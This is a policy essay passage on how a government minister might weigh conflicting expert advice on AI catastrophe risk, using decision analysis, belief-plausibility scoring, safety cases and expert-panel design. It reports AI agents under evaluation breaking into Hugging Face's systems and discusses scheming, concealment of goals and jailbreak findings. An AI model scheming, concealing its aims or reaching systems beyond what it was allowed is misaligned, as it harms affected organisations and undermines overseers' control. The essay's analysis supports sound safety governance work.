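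The two methods may be compatible, since a company could build a system without goals and also release it in steps. If the combination is safe whenever either method alone would have been, it succeeds with probability 0.7, compared with 0.4 for A's method alone. The minister should then require both, unless the drawbacks of adding B's method outweigh the 0.3 increase in the probability of success.

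Now suppose new evidence favours A, and the minister's probabilities for A and B shift to 0.6 and 0.1.

| Choice | Chance of success at first | Chance of success after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's method alone | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B's method alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Requiring both is still best unless B's method costs more than 0.1. The minister has learned a lot about who is right, but this changes the decision only if the cost of B's method is between 0.1 and 0.3. The staff would do better to estimate that cost first.

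The 0.7 depends on the methods not interfering with each other. For example, if B's engineers connect the system to new tools at each step, they may turn A's question-answering system into an agent. The minister should ask A and B whether each would still consider their own method sound if the other's were added.

If the minister can use only one method, perhaps because there is time to develop only one, the minister would choose A's and succeed with probability 0.4. Someone who knew in advance which method worked would succeed with probability 0.7, so knowing which expert is right raises the probability of success by up to 0.3. After the shift to 0.6 and 0.1, it raises it by at most 0.1.

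Real tests are imperfect. Suppose an experiment points to the working method 80% of the time. With the original probabilities, following its result raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.56, so the minister should pause to run it if the delay would do less harm than a 0.16 drop in the chance of success. After the shift, the same experiment has no value, because even if it pointed to B's method, A's would still be more likely to work (0.12 against 0.08 before rescaling) and the minister would choose it anyway.

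### Adding the option to stop

C wants the minister to stop, which avoids the catastrophe but gives up the benefits, so the value of stopping lies between 0 (catastrophe) and 1 (success). If a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good, compared with having no such system, stopping is worth 19/20, or 0.95. The minister should build only if the chance of success is above 95%. Even the combined method offers a chance far below that, so the minister would follow C's policy while believing that C is probably wrong.

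The best choice depends on the value assigned to stopping. If stopping is worth 0.5, it is better than A's method alone at 0.4 but worse than the combination at 0.7. Stopping is also worth less if somebody else builds the system anyway. A 30% chance that a careless rival causes the catastrophe would reduce the value of stopping from 0.95 to about 0.67, slightly below that of the combination.

Without C's option of stopping, a minister who can combine the methods at little cost doesn't need to know who is right. If stopping is worth 0.5, the minister would benefit from knowing whether C is right, but still wouldn't need to know which of A and B is. Knowing about C would let the minister build in the 70% of cases where a method works and stop in the other 30%. That is worth 0.85, or 0.15 more than always using the combination.

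### The case against catastrophe probabilities

The minister's 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are only judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not rely on numbers like these. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

1. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened.
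2. A forecaster can calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because impacts follow physical laws, but nobody has such a theory of AI development and its control.
3. A forecaster can offer a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They add that governments owe the public an explanation for costly restrictions, and a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

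In their view, even a good track record doesn't justify trusting the hunch. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second may overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet on questions with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

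These figures are so large because only about one question in 100 concerns a rare event. A tester could instead ask only about rare events. If 500 unrelated events each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening, almost certainly none will happen. Someone who gives each of them a 1% chance expects about five to happen, and gives less than a 1% chance that none will, so the test would soon expose the exaggeration. But a good record of forecasting dam failures would not show that someone understands AI, so the objection that there are no similar events still stands.

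A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

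Another reader pointed out that a minister needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. The minister's example partly meets this objection because it gives a chance of success for each choice.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts more of the argument. Its author, who is worried about AI, compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because looser rules would let in too much bad evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The author still doesn't want governments to loosen their scientific standards, because they expect that would lead to vaccine bans sooner than careful AI rules. They also think these standards could get people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers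 can study it. When METR tried to repeat a trial of AI programming tools, some developers dropped out because they didn't want to work without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number should not persuade the public, but a minister who refuses to state a number still has to make the judgment. If stopping is worth 0.95, a minister who lets the company proceed is acting as though the chance of success were above 95%. It is more useful to work out what the minister would have to believe for each policy to be best. If adding B's method lowers the value of the outcome by 0.05, requiring both methods is better than requiring A's alone whenever the chance that only B's works is above 5%. People who put that chance at 10% and at 60% can support the same rule, and the minister can explain it without claiming to know the exact figure.

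### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. In his example, a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so the player's "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The usual estimate of its probability, based on the three sides seen, is 1/3.

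For a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). The same probability of 25% can then describe very different opinions:

| C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

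An expert in the first row claims to know all the relevant facts, while one in the second row admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. Both groups may have seen equally little evidence for a catastrophe, with the sceptics seeing much more evidence against it, but nobody asked them whether this was so. If a minister had known that it was, they could have asked the sceptics for their evidence.

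The result of combining experts' judgments depends on what their remaining uncertainty means and, when they contradict each other, on the rule used to combine them. Suppose one independent expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remainder is ignorance in both cases, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and its plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.68, and contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, giving a belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility, which includes ignorance, is 32%.

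Dempster's rule works badly when experts make mutually exclusive claims. Suppose A is 99% certain that only A's method works, B is 99% certain that only B's does, and each assigns the remaining 1% to neither method working. The rule discards every possibility that A and B don't both allow, so it makes it 100% certain that neither method works, although both experts thought this very unlikely. Yager's rule produces almost complete ignorance, which better describes what a policymaker has learned from them.

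Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that people have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. High plausibility is also easy to misread, because a danger that nobody has studied is 100% plausible by this measure. The numbers don't determine how cautious the minister should be, but the two questions behind them are worth asking every adviser: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

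### Asking for a safety case

The minister can ask for that evidence in writing, in the form of a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. The minister would no longer have to take B's word for it, because a company that wants to use B's method would have to explain why it expects testing to reveal dangerous faults in time.

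In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that, to cause such harm, the model would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation. Tests suggested that it fell short.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. They found that it did not define severe harm or specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees could use the model. They also doubted that severe harm requires concealment. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. This shows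 that ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change, although a deliberate saboteur might have more to hide.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. A minister's staff can look for the same gap. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. If B says "our monitoring catches deception" but the test used faults that engineers had planted in a small model, an aide with no technical training can see that the claim is broader than the test.

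Safety engineers have reservations about how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI developers tend to write them once the system is finished. It points out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. It also warns of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a rubber stamp. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that people who set out to prove a system safe may overlook ways it could fail. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who would have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

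The minister already has people who would gladly argue against each proposal. A and C could write the case against B's method, B and C the case against A's, and A and B the case against stopping. Each would have to answer the objections to their own proposal in writing.

### Failure conditions and rules that tighten

A safety case should also state what would prove it wrong. B might write, "If outsiders find a harmful goal that our tests missed, this argument fails." Outside testers, whom the company can't choose or silence, would then look for such a goal. Their results can be easy for a non-expert to follow. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, says that Britain's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in early 2025 and seven to ten hours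 to find one in the latest models a year later.

The minister can attach a consequence to each failure condition. Cruxes that the advisers have already agreed on make good triggers, because people who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. A usable rule has four parts:

- the result that triggers it, such as "a model under test gains access to an outside company's computers"
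- the person or body that decides whether this has happened
- what the developer must then do, such as stop training larger models
- the evidence that would lift the restriction

An event in the summer of 2026 shows why it helps to agree on this beforehand. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed the incident that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel wrote that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

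Each of the minister's advisers could cite this incident as support. A could say that agents are the problem, B that people caught the fault and can now repair it, and C that the next one may be impossible to stop. If the minister's rule had been in force, the developer would have had to stop training larger models while the advisers argued.

The rule should also tighten if nobody runs the test, or developers will gain by not testing. Each safety case needs an expiry date, since a company may be working to improve the abilities that the case says its model lacks. But triggers work only if a warning comes before the disaster. C doubts that one will, and no list of triggers would remove that doubt. The minister can limit the possible damage by capping how much more powerful each new system may be, though C may think any increase is too large.

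### Who judges the safety case

Somebody still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and that decision again relies on tacit judgment. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case considered rating the strength of the evidence with likelihood ratios but gave only verbal ratings, because the numbers would have been "highly subjective". They had to choose their own definition of severe harm, and they judged the case using Assurance 2.0, a framework that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create. Reviewers trained in another tradition might have raised different objections.

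In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues focus on the person who makes the final decision. They worry that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked out such tests for two scenarios, one of which was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but haven't tried them on real decision-makers.

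A minister may never pass such a test on the technical parts and will have to rely on assessors. But assessors are easier to check than advisers. The minister's staff can have specialists plant ten mistakes in an old safety case, then count how many each assessor finds and how many sound steps each wrongly rejects. Assessors can see the answers the same day and learn from them. This exercise wouldn't show that they can spot a mistake nobody has thought of.

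### How institutions choose their experts

Governments have also set up bodies to summarize expert opinion. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

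The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) explains that, under its procedures, the writers should say where and why experts disagree. The report doesn't aim to decide which side is right, and it can note dissenting views if the writers fail to reach consensus.

The UN panel has 40 members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) instructed the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend people for their expertise, with a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved the selection by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States voted against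 it, and one of its diplomats complained that the process had not been transparent.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but the resolution that created the panel includes no procedure for members to record a personal dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed notes of dissent in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), while governments were still designing the panel. Without such notes, a minister can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects what all 40 members think or a compromise between two camps.

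Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and he is co-president of LawZero, whose approach is the closest to A's. A minister should therefore not treat the two bodies as fully independent of each other or of A.

American federal courts instead let each side in a lawsuit hire its own experts, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. They may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory or method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. Like other novices, judges have to evaluate experts without sharing their expertise, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist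 worried that the ruling would turn them into "amateur scientists".

The US Supreme Court dealt with tacit judgment in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). An experienced tyre engineer had concluded, mainly from looking at and feeling a burst tyre, that a defect had caused a fatal accident. The justices agreed that experience can qualify someone to testify, but upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the engineer. A court need not accept a conclusion if only the expert's word connects it to the evidence. A minister could apply the same rule to advisers who say their years in the field let them see why every other method fails.

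| | Who selects the experts | How dissent appears | Whether past accuracy counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments and international bodies nominate the advisers | The report explains disagreements and can note dissenting views | Not a stated criterion |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | The panel documents scientific disagreement but has no set procedure for personal dissent | Not a stated criterion |
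| US federal courts | Each side hires its own, and a judge screens them | Rival experts testify and face cross-examination | The method's error rate can count, and lawyers can raise a witness's past mistakes |

All three exclusive claims might fail the Daubert test, since nobody has tried any of the methods on a system this powerful or knows how often they fail. In a lawsuit, the side that has to prove its case usually loses if the judge excludes its only expert. The minister also has to decide which side bears the burden of proof. If the minister excludes all three advisers, the company can't train its system if it must show that the system is safe, but may go ahead if the government must show that it is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, while a required safety case puts it on the developer. Technical experts can't settle who should bear it, because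 that depends on whether the country would rather risk blocking a safe system or allowing a dangerous one.

Neither AI panel lists past accuracy among its criteria for choosing members, and doing so would be hard while few candidates have long records. The panels could start building those records now. The UN panel reports every year, so its members could each assign probabilities to 20 results they expect before the next report. Governments would then know more about the members' judgment when the first three-year terms end in 2029, and could use the scores as performance weights if they differed enough between members.
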